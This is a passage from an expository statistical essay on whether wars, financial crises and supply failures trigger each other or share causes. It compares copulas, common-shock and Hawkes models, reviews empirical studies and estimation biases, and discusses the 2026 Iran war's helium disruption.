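Sklar's theorem gives a single copula when the variables are continuous, as helium supply is. But many historical records show only whether a war or crisis happened in a given year, and Christian Genest and Johanna Nešlehová warned in *A Primer on Copulas for Count Data* (2007) that many copulas fit such yes-or-no events equally well.

If two disruptions each happen in 5 percent of years, the record can be used to estimate the copula C at only one point, C(0.05, 0.05). If both happen in 2.6 percent of years, a Clayton copula with θ = 1 fits perfectly, and so does a Gaussian copula with a correlation of about 0.81. But for worse disruptions, with a 0.1 percent chance each, the chance of the second given the first is 50 percent under the Clayton copula and 28 percent under the Gaussian. The record contains no information about severity, so this difference comes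 entirely from the forecaster's choice of copula.

Counts of shocks per year have the same problem, though they fix the copula at more points. If most years have no war and no crisis, most pairs of years tie, and Kendall's tau then depends on how common the shocks are as well as on how strongly they depend on each other. A low tau may therefore only mean that wars and crises are both rare.

### What a copula leaves out

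Unlike a Hawkes process, a copula of yearly outcomes does not represent order, direction or delay. In the Clayton example, a helium shortage and a lending crisis each have a 51 percent chance of occurring in a year when the other does. This is a correct forecast for someone who learns that one of the two has happened, but it does not show whether preventing the shortage would prevent the crisis. An excitation matrix can hold separate numbers for the effect of wars on finance and the effect of finance on wars, whereas a copula gives only a single probability that both happen.

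A copula fitted to yearly data will also make the link between wars and financial crises look weaker than it is, because some crises fall in a later calendar year than the wars that trigger them. The copula will treat these as separate years with only one disruption each. If wars start at random times of the year and trigger crises after an average of six months, with the exponential kernel used earlier, about 43 percent of the crises they trigger directly will fall in a later calendar year.

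Li's copula links default times rather than yearly outcomes, so it does include dates. When one borrower defaults, the model's estimate of the other's risk changes immediately. But the size of that change comes from the formula the user chose, not from evidence about how one default affects another borrower.

In common-shock models the disruptions happen at the same moment, while triggering takes time. In the first Marshall-Olkin example, if one disruption happens on a particular day, the other has about a 50 percent chance of happening that same day. If one triggers the other after an average of six months, that chance is well under 1 percent. This difference helps tell the two mechanisms apart only if the dates are accurate, and a common cause can also work slowly, as when a closed strait cuts off helium before it damages banks.

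### Models with both common shocks and triggering

A war may begin with an outside event and then spread through triggering. In 2011 Angelos Dassios and Hongbiao Zhao combined the two in what they called the dynamic contagion process, which Laub and colleagues describe in their review. Apart from a term for the starting level, the rate is

λ(t) = μ + Σ Y_i · e^(−β(t − t_i)) + Σ X_j · e^(−β(t − s_j))

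The first sum is the ordinary Hawkes effect, in which the shock at time t_i raises the rate by Y_i. The second sum covers outside events, which arrive at times s_j as a Poisson process and each raise the rate by X_j. Both Y_i and X_j can be random. The model reduces to a Hawkes process with an exponential kernel if the second sum is dropped and Y_i is constant. If only the first sum is dropped, shocks trigger nothing, and the rate rises only when outside events arrive. Dropping both sums leaves a Poisson process. All the effects fade at the same speed β, which keeps the formulas for the mean and variance simple.

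With the values used in earlier sections, β = 2 and Y = 1, each shock directly triggers half a shock on average. Suppose μ is 0.10 and an outside event, such as a neighbour's collapse, happens once in ten years and raises the rate by 1. Each such event also directly causes half a shock on average, so together they add 0.05 shocks a year. The long-run rate is (0.10 + 0.05)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.3 a year, as before. The chance of at least one shock within a year is 43 percent after a collapse and 12 percent when nothing has happened recently, allowing for new outside events in both cases. A collapse in this model makes shocks more likely without causing any immediately, which may suit political events better than the Marshall-Olkin model does. A forecaster could let the same collapse raise the rates of war, financial crisis and supply failure together.

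Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, combine the ideas differently in the model of financial AI agents mentioned in the previous section. The harm from agent k over a given period is

H_k = a_k · J + E_k

J is the total size of the jumps that hit the whole group, such as a fault in a shared AI model, and a_k is agent k's exposure to them. E_k is agent k's own harm. A separate Hawkes process models contagion between agents.

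The two parts respond to different remedies. As the group grows, the agents' own harms average out, but the common jump does not. In one simulation with invented parameters, the expected harm per agent was 0.35, while the average in the worst 5 percent of cases levelled off at about 1.3 as the group grew. Without the common jump, that worst-case average fell towards the overall average of 0.30. Contagion depends on the links between agents. If each failure directly triggers 1.5 others on average, cascades can grow without limit, but splitting the agents into two isolated halves cuts the number to 0.75 and every cascade ends. The split does not protect against a fault in a model that both halves use.

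Nagaraj and Lee also show that a group of agents can create its own common factor. They modelled agents that share no software but imitate each other, weakly in normal times and strongly in the 3 percent of cases with bad conditions. Average harm more than doubled in the bad cases, even though no outside shock hit all the agents. Running different AI models would not have helped, and splitting the agents into separate groups reduced the excess harm only slowly.

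Their results for the common jump assume that the agents' own harms are independent, so they do not cover a jump that also sets off a cascade. In the previous section's excitation matrix, a financial crisis led to 1.54 shocks on average, including itself, and a supply failure to 1.15. As a rough estimate, an outside event that caused one of each would therefore lead to about 2.7 shocks, of which a common-shock model without triggering would count only the first two.

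## The record of wars, financial crises and supply failures

Whether these models suit real wars and crises depends on whether such shocks cluster in the historical record. Wars around the world break out almost at random, but fighting within a war comes in bursts, and currency crises often follow banking crises. No record of failures in the supply of industrial materials is long enough to show whether they cluster.

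### Outbreaks of war

In the 1940s the physicist Lewis Fry Richardson argued that wars start as a Poisson process with a constant rate. Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, restates the results of a test he published in 2018, which used 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003, each with at least 1,000 battle deaths. A new war began every 1.91 years on average, and the longest gap was 18 years.

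The gaps are consistent with Richardson's claim. If wars followed a Poisson process, about 13 percent of simulated records would fit the model at least as badly as the real record does. Researchers who use this test usually reject a model when that figure is below 10 percent, so the Poisson process narrowly passes.

The test could easily miss mild triggering, because Clauset measured the gaps between the starts of wars in whole years and fitted the model only to gaps of at least one year. If one war triggers another after six months on average, more than half of the triggered wars begin in the same calendar year as the wars that triggered them, so those gaps do not affect the fit.

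Counting wars per decade would not help much in detecting weak triggering. If each war triggered 0.2 others on average (a branching ratio of 0.2), with the same six-month delay, the variance of the number of wars per decade would be about 1.5 times the Poisson value. With 18 decades of data, a standard test would detect the difference only about 40 percent of the time. If each war triggered 0.5 others, the variance would be 3.7 times the Poisson value and the test would almost always detect it. The record is therefore evidence against strong triggering between wars worldwide, but not against a branching ratio of 0.1 or 0.2.

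Chance could explain why so many of the wars that began between 1914 and 1939, including both world wars, were large. Ten of them each killed at least 26,625 people in battle, or one such war every 2.7 years, compared with one every 12.8 years from 1940 to 2003. Clauset simulated alternative histories by keeping the real starting dates and reassigning the death tolls at random. About 11 percent of these histories had a period at least as violent as 1914–1939, and 62 percent had one at least as peaceful as the decades after 1940. The simulations don't test whether the starting dates themselves are clustered, because every simulated history used the real dates.

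They also show that a change in the background rate would take a long time to detect. He estimates that the lull in large wars would have to continue for about another century to be statistically distinguishable from chance.

*On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2015) covers armed conflicts since 1500 and finds that the timing of those with more than 25,000 casualties is consistent with a Poisson process at a constant rate.

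Wars can at least be compared by their death tolls, whereas the different kinds of shock have no common scale. Above about 7,000 battle deaths, the sizes of wars follow a power law, much as earthquakes follow the Gutenberg-Richter law. With Clauset's estimated exponent, wars above a given death toll in this range are only about 3.4 times as common as wars above ten times that toll. A forecaster can therefore use medium-sized wars to estimate the frequency of the largest ones.

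### Repeated conflicts between the same states

A worldwide list of wars can look random even if the wars within each rivalry do not. If fifty pairs of rival states each fight in bursts, independently of the other pairs, most neighbouring entries on the combined list will involve different pairs. This hides the bursts, so the list looks like a Poisson process.

*Testing the power-law hypothesis of the interconflict interval* (Okamoto, Yoshimoto and colleagues, 2023) measured the time from the end of one conflict to the start of the next between the same two states, using 2,369 gaps from 1816 to 2014. The conflicts include threats and shows of force as well as wars. Between about 250 days and 55 years, the gaps follow a power law with an exponent of about 1.3. An earlier version of the paper, also from 2023, also analyzed all the pairs together, and the gaps between conflicts anywhere in the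 world then looked exponential, as Richardson had suggested.

Under that power law, half of the gaps in this range are shorter than about three years, although the average is about eight. Among pairs of states that fight again within 55 years of their last conflict, those that have been at peace for one year have a 27 percent chance of fighting in the second. After ten years of peace, the chance for the following year is 7 percent. A Poisson process would give the same chance in both years. Many pairs never fight again, so the chance for an average pair is lower.

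This is good evidence of clustering but weaker evidence of triggering, because some pairs of states are always more hostile than others. If every pair fought at its own constant rate, the hostile pairs would produce most of the short gaps and the other pairs most of the long ones, and the pooled gaps could look much like a power law. Okamoto and colleagues instead propose that a state dissatisfied with the settlement after one conflict eventually starts the next.

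A forecast of whether a new war will start anywhere can therefore begin with a constant rate, but a forecast of a second war between two states that have just stopped fighting should begin with a much higher rate.

### Violence within a conflict

Clustering is easier to see within a conflict because there are many more events. *Universal bursty behaviour in human violent conflicts* covers attacks in Iraq from 2003 to 2005, in Afghanistan from 2008 to 2010 and in Northern Ireland from 1969 to 2001. In all three, the gaps between attacks ranged very widely, even when the researchers left out the less deadly attacks.

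*Bayesian spatiotemporal modelling of political violence and conflict events* (Browning, Patten and colleagues, 2024) fitted Hawkes processes to weekly counts of events in Bangladesh, Nepal, Pakistan and Sri Lanka from 2010 to 2014, modelling six types of event separately, including battles, protests and riots. Models in which events raised the rate of later events in the same district fitted better than a model with a constant rate in each district. Letting events also raise the rate in nearby districts did not clearly improve or worsen the fit. A triggering effect that fell by the same proportion each week fitted about as well as one that followed a power law.

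The strength of triggering varied widely. It was close to zero in several cases, especially in Sri Lanka, either because there were few events or because a steady background rate already explained them. In Bangladesh and Pakistan, the effects of an event generally lasted longer than in the other two countries. But the background rate in these models varied only by place, not over time, so a tense few months could look like triggering.

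Browning and colleagues then forecast the first three months of 2015. The number of events usually fell within the forecast range, but the model missed a surge of riots, protests and bombings during a political crisis in Bangladesh. The preceding year had been quiet, so there were few recent events to raise the forecast. A Hawkes process can help forecast the course of a crisis once it has begun, but it gives little warning beforehand.

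Self-exciting models have also often been applied to terrorism. *Mathematical Models of Radicalization and Terrorism* (Chuang and D'Orsogna, 2019) reviews this work and also describes a theory that terrorism rises and falls in waves of about 40 years as generations of groups form and fade. In such a wave, the background rate of attacks changes over decades, while attacks trigger further attacks within weeks or months, so the same record could reflect both effects.

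### Banking and currency crises

The best-known evidence that one kind of financial crisis follows another concerns banking and currency crises, together called "twin crises". In a banking crisis, runs or losses force banks to close, merge or accept a rescue. In a currency crisis, investors sell a country's currency until it falls sharply or the central bank spends much of its reserves defending it. *The Twin Crises* (Kaminsky and Reinhart, 1996) found that banking problems help predict currency crises, but currency crises do not help predict banking crises.

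The version that Graciela Kaminsky and Carmen Reinhart published in 1999 covers 20 countries from 1970 to 1995, with 76 currency crises and 26 banking crises. It gives these frequencies for a period of two years:

| Type of crisis | Chance in any two years | Chance after the other type begins |
|---|---|---|
| Currency crisis | 29% | 46% |
| Banking crisis | 10% | 8% |

The 46 percent is 12 of the 26 banking crises. If banking crises made no difference, we would expect about 7.5 of the 26 to be followed by a currency crisis, and 12 or more would occur by chance about 5 percent of the time. So the difference is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

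If banking crises caused all of the extra 4.5 currency crises, each banking crisis triggered about 0.17 currency crises on average. That is close to the 0.2 assumed in an earlier section's worked example for the effect of one financial crisis on the next. The true triggering effect is probably smaller, because Kaminsky and Reinhart thought common causes explained the sequence better than banking crises causing currency crises. Financial liberalisation, such as lifting limits on lending and interest rates, usually came before the banking crises and helped predict them.

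The link also depends on the period and the country. In the 1970s, when governments regulated banks tightly, these countries had 26 currency crises and only three banking crises. A model fitted to that decade would have shown almost no connection. *Banking and Currency Crises* (Glick and Hutchison, 1999) covers 90 countries from 1975 to 1997 and finds that twin crises were most common in emerging markets with liberalised financial systems. A single excitation matrix for all countries and decades would hide these differences.

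### Economic disasters

Economists who study rare disasters look at very large falls in consumption or output, whatever the cause. Michael Nowotny's *Disaster Begets Crisis* (2011) models these disasters as self-exciting, meaning that one disaster raises the chance of others. Investors therefore have reason to become more cautious after a disaster.

Disasters last so long that it is hard to tell from the data whether one leads to another. *Crises and Recoveries in an Empirical Model of Consumption Disasters*, by Nakamura, Steinsson and colleagues, uses more than a century of consumer spending data from 24 countries. It estimates that in an average disaster, consumption falls by about 30 percent over six years, then recovers about half of the loss.

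If a researcher recorded each of those six years as a separate disaster, five would follow an earlier one. A Hawkes process could then fit them with a branching ratio of about 0.83, even if no disaster ever triggered another. The stock market estimates had a similar problem, since many of the jumps belonged to the same crisis. Recording only the first year of each disaster avoids this but leaves far fewer events.

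Disasters also tend to strike many countries together, as in the world wars and the Great Depression. Nakamura and colleagues therefore allowed the timing of disasters to be correlated across countries. Twenty-four countries over a century provide 2,400 annual observations, but a world war that hits fifteen countries is closer to one piece of evidence than to fifteen.

### What wars do to economies

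*The Price of War* (Federle, Meier and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent evidence on how war affects the economy. It combines economic data for 60 countries since 1870 with a list of 694 cases in which a war began on a country's territory, and uses the locations of 1,737 battles to identify where wars between states took place. It then compares each economy after the start of a war with its earlier trend, allowing for larger effects in wars with more casualties relative to the population.

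| Outcome | Country where the war is fought | Close trading partner outside the war |
|---|---|---|
| Output | Falls by nearly 10%, with the low point after about four years | Falls by 2% |
| Consumer prices | Rise by about 20%, with the peak after six years | Rise by less |
| Share prices | Fall by 20% over six years | Fall by less |

These figures are for a war of average intensity. An earlier draft, *The Price of War* (Federle, Meier and colleagues, 2024), covered only large wars between states and put the fall in output at 30 percent, so the average is a poor guide to the worst cases.

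The close trading partner in the table imported goods worth 3 percent of its own output from the country at war. Countries with almost no such trade and no shared border were largely unaffected. On average, output did not fall in states that fought abroad, probably because military spending made up for the disruption.

Spillovers matter because wars in neighboring countries are common. In any year, a country has a 6 percent chance of being the site of a war and a 20 percent chance of bordering one. Bordering a war is about five times as frequent as having a financial crisis.

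Federle and colleagues also tested whether economic trouble comes before war. Rising inflation and slowing growth tended to precede civil and colonial wars, but not wars between states. They found only six wars between states in which short-term economic motives were important. When they left those six out, earlier growth and inflation did not help predict the rest, and the estimated effects of war were close to those for the full list. The worked example assumed that financial crises and supply failures trigger no wars, which is reasonable for wars between states but looks wrong for civil wars.

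The exponential kernel used so far fits the slow decline poorly, because it is highest on the first day, while output reaches its low point about four years after a war starts. A kernel that rises before it falls would fit the data better. However, a gradual fall in output has no single date and is not itself a shock. The estimates make it plausible that wars raise the chance of financial crises, but they don't show how many crises wars trigger.

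Evidence on supply covers an earlier period and is less direct. *Warfare Ignited Price Contagion Dynamics in Early Modern Europe* (2024) measures how strongly price changes in one city were followed by price changes in others. These spillovers increased during the major wars of the 17th and 18th centuries and were significantly higher two years after a war began. The relationship was stronger when the years 1628 to 1648, most of the Thirty Years' War, were excluded. This exclusion is a reason for caution, as it was in the earthquake benchmark that left out Japan's largest earthquake.

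### Overlapping shocks in 175 countries

These studies follow one link at a time. Delannoy, Verzier and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of the polycrisis*, instead counted how often shocks of many kinds occurred together in 175 countries from 1970 to 2019. They combined existing datasets into six categories:

| Category | Examples |
|---|---|
| Climatic | Droughts, floods, storms, wildfires |
| Geophysical | Earthquakes, volcanic activity |
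| Ecological | Failures of food production, infectious diseases |
| Economic | Banking, currency and government debt crises |
| Technological | Industrial accidents, explosions, transport disasters |
| Conflict | Terrorist attacks, wars within and between states |

The study counted a co-occurrence whenever two types of shock struck the same country in the same year. A country with a flood, a currency crisis and a terrorist attack in 1991 therefore adds three pairs to that year's total. The study then compared the total with a theoretical maximum, in which every country has every type of shock each year.

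Co-occurrence of shocks rose in most of the world from 1970 to 2000. It reached nearly 1.75 percent of the maximum in Asia around 2000 and peaked at between 0.5 and 1 percent in the other regions. After 2000 it fell in every region except the Middle East and Africa, where it levelled off. Delannoy and colleagues conclude that this contradicts the common claim that shocks keep becoming more numerous and interconnected.

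The most common pairs of shocks all involved terrorist attacks, which outnumber every other type by about a hundred to one. The attacks occurred most often with civil conflicts, floods and currency crises. The most common pairs without terrorism were floods with currency crises, civil conflicts with currency crises, and floods with storms.

Delannoy and colleagues warn that two shocks in the same country and year need not be causally connected. Floods and currency crises may often coincide simply because both are common. The totals also don't show whether shocks occurred together more often than chance would predict. If two independent types of shock each have a 10 percent chance of occurring in a year, they coincide in 1 percent of years. If each chance doubles to 20 percent, they coincide in 4 percent of years, four times as often, even though they are still independent.

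Better reporting could have the same effect. The main disaster database became more systematic over time, and the recorded number of technological shocks rose from about 25 a year in the 1970s to about 150 between 1985 and 2000. Some of that increase may be real, but part of it probably reflects better records. Delannoy and colleagues suspect that more consistent reporting after 2000 also explains why co-occurrence stopped rising. If so, neither the rise in co-occurrence nor its end is good evidence about the underlying risk.

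The method also leaves out much that matters for chip production. It does not account for the severity of shocks because records of deaths and losses are too inconsistent. It covers failures of food production but not trade disputes or shortages of industrial gases. And because it only counts pairs of shocks within one country, a war in the Gulf that causes a helium shortage in Taiwan would not count as a co-occurrence.

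### The 2026 Iran war

The Iran war is a recent example of such a chain across borders. It began with strikes on Iran on 28 February 2026, and the Strait of Hormuz was then effectively closed. Oil prices rose because about a fifth of the world's oil normally passes through the strait. The war also cut off about 30 percent of the world's helium, and Taiwan's chipmakers depended heavily on Qatar for helium. Euro area banks then tightened credit in the second quarter, and China briefly banned helium exports in July.

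The dates are consistent with triggering at the start of the chain, and the mechanism is known. The war therefore led to at least one supply failure, or two if China's ban counts. The disruption in the Gulf caused both the higher oil price and the helium shortage, so neither caused the other. Credit tightened, but this was not a financial crisis.

Growth held up better than the chain might suggest. The IMF's April, July and October forecasts all put world growth in 2026 near 3.1 percent. Investment in AI kept rising, despite the IMF's warning in April that a long war could slow it. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026) puts the increase in the four companies' capital spending at 77 percent in a year, much of it for data centres.

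AI systems also kept improving. METR, which evaluates AI models, measures their "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes in half of its attempts. In November 2026, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* reported that time horizons on its mainly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that pace, they would have grown about fivefold between the first strikes and the report.

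The helium surplus from before the war partly explains this outcome. The outcome also fits earlier wars, in which Federle and colleagues found large losses where the fighting took place, smaller ones among close trading partners and little effect elsewhere. A war in the Gulf can therefore do great damage there without changing world growth much.

It is also too early to rule out further effects. In the worked example, about a fifth of the shocks that a war triggers directly would arrive more than nine months after it began, and output in earlier wars took years to reach its low point. METR's measure would probably react late to a chip shortage, because companies trained many of the 2026 models on chips made before the war. Companies also plan and order data centres well in advance, so this year's spending partly reflects decisions made before February.

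One war is not enough to determine how strongly wars trigger financial crises. Under the excitation matrix in the worked example, 70 percent of wars set off no financial crisis, directly or indirectly, so the matrix would usually predict this outcome. It would be only slightly more likely if wars never triggered financial crises. The helium shortage is equally weak evidence about how often wars cause supply failures, because people study the Iran war partly for its effects on supply. To estimate that frequency, a researcher would need a list of all comparable wars, including those not followed by shortages of raw materials.

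## Telling triggering from shared causes when events are few

Currency crises often follow banking crises, but it is hard to tell whether one causes the other or both have the same cause. If the background rate of crises changes over time but a forecaster fits a Hawkes process that holds it constant, the fit can show self-excitation even when no shock triggers another.

### A quiet decade and a dangerous one

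Suppose a country has one shock in a quiet decade and five in the dangerous decade that follows. Within each decade the shocks arrive as a Poisson process, at 0.1 a year and then at 0.5, so the true branching ratio is zero. A forecaster who does not know the rate changed pools the two decades and fits a Hawkes process with a constant background rate.

The simplest fit uses only the counts. Over periods much longer than a cluster lasts, the variance of the number of shocks in a Hawkes process is 1/(1 − n)² times the mean. Turning this around gives

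n = 1 − √(mean/variance)

which *Branching ratio approximation for the self-exciting Hawkes process* (2014) uses as a quick estimate for financial markets. Counts of 1 and 5 have a mean of 3 and a sample variance of 8, so n comes out at 0.39. The forecaster concludes that earlier shocks triggered almost two in five of the shocks, when they triggered none.

More data make the error worse. Suppose the forecaster also counts smaller shocks, and the dangerous decade still has five times as many shocks as the quiet one.

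| Shocks in the quiet decade | Shocks in the dangerous decade | Estimated n | Chance of so uneven a split at a constant rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.39 | 22% |
| 10 | 50 | 0.81 | Less than one in a million |
| 100 | 500 | 0.94 | Practically zero |

A forecaster cannot rule out a constant rate from six shocks. Sixty are enough to do so, but a Hawkes process with n = 0.81 is the wrong model to use instead.

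The dates of the shocks within the dangerous decade could help distinguish triggering from a shared cause. If shocks triggered each other after six months on average, the fifty shocks would come in bunches with gaps between them, while a Poisson process would scatter them. Five shocks would be too few to show the difference, and if triggering took years, even fifty might look scattered.

### The dispute over financial markets

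Researchers have disagreed about n even in financial markets, which produce millions of events. In *Quantifying reflexivity in financial markets*, Filimonov and Sornette (2012) studied 24 million price changes between 1998 and 2010 in E-mini futures, contracts on the S&P 500 index of US shares. They fitted a Hawkes process with an exponential kernel and a constant background rate to windows of 10 to 30 minutes. Their estimate of n was about 0.3 until mid-2000 and between 0.7 and 0.8 from 2007. This would mean that, by 2007, more than 70 percent of price changes were reactions to earlier price changes rather than to news. Filimonov and Sornette attributed the rise to automated trading.

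They also compared two sharp falls in 2010. On 27 April, after a rating agency downgraded Greek debt, n hardly changed. On 6 May, when automated traders turned one large sale into a "flash crash", n rose from 0.72 to 0.95. It was already unusually high about a quarter of an hour before trading peaked.

Hardiman, Bercot and Bouchaud (2013), in *Critical reflexivity in financial markets*, fitted a power-law kernel to two months of data at a time and found n close to 1 throughout 1998–2011. In a process with n = 1, outside news would account for almost none of the price changes. They argued that the earlier study had missed slow reactions because it looked at no more than half an hour at a time. As trading sped up, more reactions fell inside that window, so n seemed to rise. To test this, they simulated markets with n = 1 in every year and applied the earlier method, which gave values below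 1 that rose steadily from 1998.

The dispute then turned to the background rate. The number of price changes per day varied by a factor of two to five within two months. In *Apparent criticality and calibration issues in the Hawkes self-excited point process model*, Filimonov and Sornette (2013) simulated each trading day as a Poisson process with that day's actual number of price changes, joined the days together and fitted a Hawkes process. No simulated event triggered another, yet the estimate of n stayed near 1 for almost the whole 14 years. This is the same problem as in the two-decade example, with days instead of decades. The usual check of a fitted model did not detect it.

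Smaller changes also caused large errors. When the true n was 0.5, joining two series whose background rates differed by 40 percent gave an estimate of 0.9.

Hardiman and colleagues corrected for the average pattern of a trading day, which is busy at the open and close and quieter at lunchtime. But many days differ from it. On 18 September 2007, for example, trading jumped when the US Federal Reserve cut interest rates by more than investors expected. A correction based on the average day leaves most of that jump in the data, where it looks like self-excitation.

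Later studies let the background rate vary and used a statistical criterion to decide how much. A background that is too rigid makes the estimate of n too high, while one that can follow every burst of activity pushes it towards zero. *The endo–exo problem in high frequency financial price fluctuations and rejecting criticality* (Wheatley, Wehrli and Sornette, 2019) used this method and strongly rejected n = 1. *Scale-, Time- and Asset-Dependence of Hawkes Process Estimates* (Sornette, Wehrli and Wheatley, 2020) found that assuming a constant background rate has little effect on the estimate in windows of up to two hours but can raise it by as much as 0.3 in windows of several days.

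*The excess volatility puzzle explained by financial noise amplification from endogenous feedbacks* (Wehrli and Sornette, 2022) gives estimates for two markets. *Hawkes process model with a time-dependent background rate* (2017) gives one for futures on Japan's Nikkei 225 share index, using a background rate that can jump when economic news comes out.

| Study | Market | Background rate | Estimated n |
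|---|---|---|---|
| Filimonov and Sornette | E-mini, 1998 to mid-2000 | Constant for 10 to 30 minutes | About 0.3 |
| Filimonov and Sornette | E-mini, from 2007 | Constant for 10 to 30 minutes | 0.7–0.8 |
| Hardiman and colleagues | E-mini, 1998–2011 | Average daily pattern | About 1 |
| Wehrli and Sornette | E-mini, 2019 | Flexible | About 0.8 |
| Wehrli and Sornette | Euro against dollar, 2016 | Flexible | About 0.6 |
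| *Hawkes process model with a time-dependent background rate* | Nikkei 225 mini | Flexible | 0.41 |

For recent E-mini trading, an estimate of n at about 0.8 has held up better than an estimate of 1. The question isn't fully settled, partly because Sornette co-wrote all the papers cited here that reject n = 1. A model with a flexible background rate may also mistake real triggering that takes days for background activity. And Wehrli and Sornette found that large price moves, taken alone, sometimes give values of n at or above 1.

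For wars and crises, the danger is greater, because the records span many decades and nobody can shorten the window to two hours.

### Contagion among bankrupt companies

Corporate defaults raise the same question with fewer events. Companies tend to default at the same time, and in *Common Failings* (2007) Sanjiv Das, Darrell Duffie, Nikunj Kapadia and Leandro Saita tested whether observable conditions explain why. They estimated the default rates of US companies from 1979 to 2004 using each company's finances and share price, along with interest rates and the stock market. They then divided the 26 years into periods of unequal length, so that the model predicted the same number of defaults in each. If observable conditions fully explained the clustering, the actual numbers would follow a Poisson distribution, but they varied more than that distribution predicts.

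The extra clustering could come from contagion, from a hidden risk that many companies share, or from a model that left out something observable. In *Correlation in Corporate Defaults* (2010), David Lando and Mads Stenbo Nielsen used almost the same defaults but a different set of variables and could not reject the Poisson distribution, which is a reason to suspect the original model. They also pointed out that the test misses contagion when one company's default lowers another's share price, because the model treats the lower price as an observable condition.

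In *Exploring the Sources of Default Clustering* (2018), Shahriar Azizpour, Kay Giesecke and Gustavo Schwenkler used one model in which the default rate depended on observable conditions, a hidden factor that drifted over time, and contagion, represented by a Hawkes term in which larger defaults had larger effects. They rejected the version without contagion. The model with all three parts left no significant clustering unexplained.

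Contagion and hidden risk can be separated because they change the default rate in different ways. Contagion makes the rate jump on the day of a default, by more if the default is large, and the increase then fades. A hidden factor drifts independently of when defaults occur. The method works only if the hidden factor changes gradually, because one that jumped, as it might after a sudden political event, would look much more like contagion. It also needs many hundreds of defaults, more than the number of crises in any list of financial crises.

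### What a few dozen shocks can show

With a few dozen shocks, the estimate of n would be imprecise even if historians could work out from documents exactly which shocks triggered which. With 36 shocks, the standard error of n would then be √(n/36), or about 0.12 if n is 0.5, so a 95 percent interval would run from about 0.27 to 0.73. Narrowing it to 0.4–0.6 would take about 190 shocks. The interval is wider if only the dates of the shocks are known.

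Single entries in an excitation matrix are still harder to estimate. Even if historians knew for certain that five wars had triggered two financial crises, the average number of crises triggered per war could plausibly be anything from 0.05 to 1.4. In Kaminsky and Reinhart's data, 12 of the 26 banking crises preceded a currency crisis, and the average number of extra currency crises per banking crisis could be anywhere from zero to almost 0.4.

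Filimonov and Sornette note that fits to finite samples, such as short records, also make n too low. Shocks from before the record may have triggered some of those in it, and the fit counts those triggered shocks as background. The size of the bias depends on the kernel. With the exponential kernel used in earlier sections, only about 1 percent of the triggered shocks in a 40-year record would have a trigger from before it began. With the power-law kernel that fades slowest (p = 1.2), the share would be 37 percent. This bias is in the opposite direction to the one from a changing background rate, but there is no reason to expect the two to cancel.

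A *bootstrap* shows how uncertain an estimate is. The forecaster fits the model, simulates perhaps a thousand records of the same length from it, and fits the model again to each one. The spread of the new estimates gives an interval for n, and the difference between their average and the original estimate shows the bias. Every record simulated from the fitted Hawkes process has a constant background rate, so this bootstrap cannot reveal whether the real background rate changed. The forecaster should also simulate records from a Poisson process with a changing rate and see how often fitting the Hawkes model to them gives an equally high n, which would happen regularly in the two-decade example.

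A *Bayesian* fit combines the record with a prior belief about n. For the effect of wars on financial crises, a forecaster can express that belief as a number of crises triggered by a number of imagined past wars. Suppose one forecaster's prior is equivalent to 1.5 crises in five wars, and a sceptic's to half a crisis in ten. After both learn of five real wars that triggered two crises, the first estimates (1.5 + 2)/(5 + 5) = 0.35 crises per war and the sceptic 0.17. After 500 real wars that triggered 200 crises, both would estimate about 0.4. Because there are so few real wars, the prior strongly affects the estimate, and forecasters should publish results for several priors.

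The definition of a shock can matter more than any of this, as it did for economic disasters. If we count all twelve shocks in the first section's hypothetical country and assume that the four wars triggered the other eight, we get n = 8/12, or 0.67, but if we count each of the four terrible years as one crisis, we find no triggering.

Inexact dates add to the problem. Filimonov and Sornette's ten-minute windows from 1998 contained about 150 price changes on average, with times recorded to the nearest second. Choosing the times within each second at random made the estimate of n vary with a standard deviation of 0.13 to 0.18. They also simulated a Poisson process with seven events a second, grouped the events by second and then spread each group over only a few milliseconds. The estimate was 0.86, although the true value was zero. A historian who assigns 1 January to every event known only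 by its year would create false clusters in the same way.

### Asking experts which risks spread

If the record is too short, experts might supply the missing information. *Failure dynamics of the global risk network* (Szymanski, Lin and colleagues, 2013) used a World Economic Forum survey of more than 1,000 experts on 50 global risks, from financial failure to water shortages. The experts rated how likely each risk was to occur within ten years, on a scale from 1 to 5, and named pairs of risks that influence each other. Their answers gave 515 links, or about 21 per risk.

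Szymanski and colleagues then searched news, academic articles and Wikipedia to decide whether each risk was active in each month from 2000 to 2012. In their model, an inactive risk can start by itself or because a linked risk is active, and an active risk can end. The experts' ratings determine how the risks differ, so the model needs only three parameters, one each for starting, spreading and continuing.

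In the best fit, each active linked risk adds 38 percent of a risk's baseline rate of starting, so three of them more than double that rate. On average, about 14 of the 50 risks are active at any time. Severe income disparity has the greatest potential to set off other risks, followed by chronic fiscal imbalances and rising greenhouse gas emissions. Cyber attacks often start by themselves but have little potential to set off other risks.

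The evidence for spreading is weaker than these results suggest. Adding the links made the 13-year record about 90 times as probable, which is statistically significant for one extra parameter. But the model without links fitted nearly as well, with the risks' own starting rates 2.5 times as high. Spreading causes roughly 60 percent of new outbreaks in the first model and none in the second, yet 7,800 monthly observations only modestly favour the first. A third model, which ignored the experts' ratings, fitted far worse than both. The experts seem to have known which risks were common, but that is easier than knowing which ones cause others.

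The model also leaves out shared causes. Each risk's own starting rate is constant, so if the 2008 crisis activated several linked risks over a few months, the fit would wrongly attribute some of those activations to spread between risks, as in the two-decade example. The links have no direction, so income disparity affects fiscal imbalances as strongly as fiscal imbalances affect income disparity, apart from differences in how vulnerable each risk is. The experts gave their answers for a report published in 2013, when they already knew what had happened since 2000, so a good fit to those years doesn't show that their answers could have predicted them.

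Many of the 50 risks are lasting conditions rather than shocks. In simulations, severe income disparity was active 90 percent of the time. When Szymanski and colleagues let a single risk start a cascade and switched off all other causes, some cascades lasted more than eight centuries. Cascades that long are strange in a model of crises, but less so in a model of lasting conditions such as inequality and greenhouse gases.

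A survey to help tell triggering from shared causes would ask about dated events and about each direction of triggering separately. For example, it could ask how many of the next 20 wars in oil-producing regions would set off a banking crisis within two years that would not have happened otherwise. The answers could serve as priors in a Bayesian fit.

### A proposed crisis observatory

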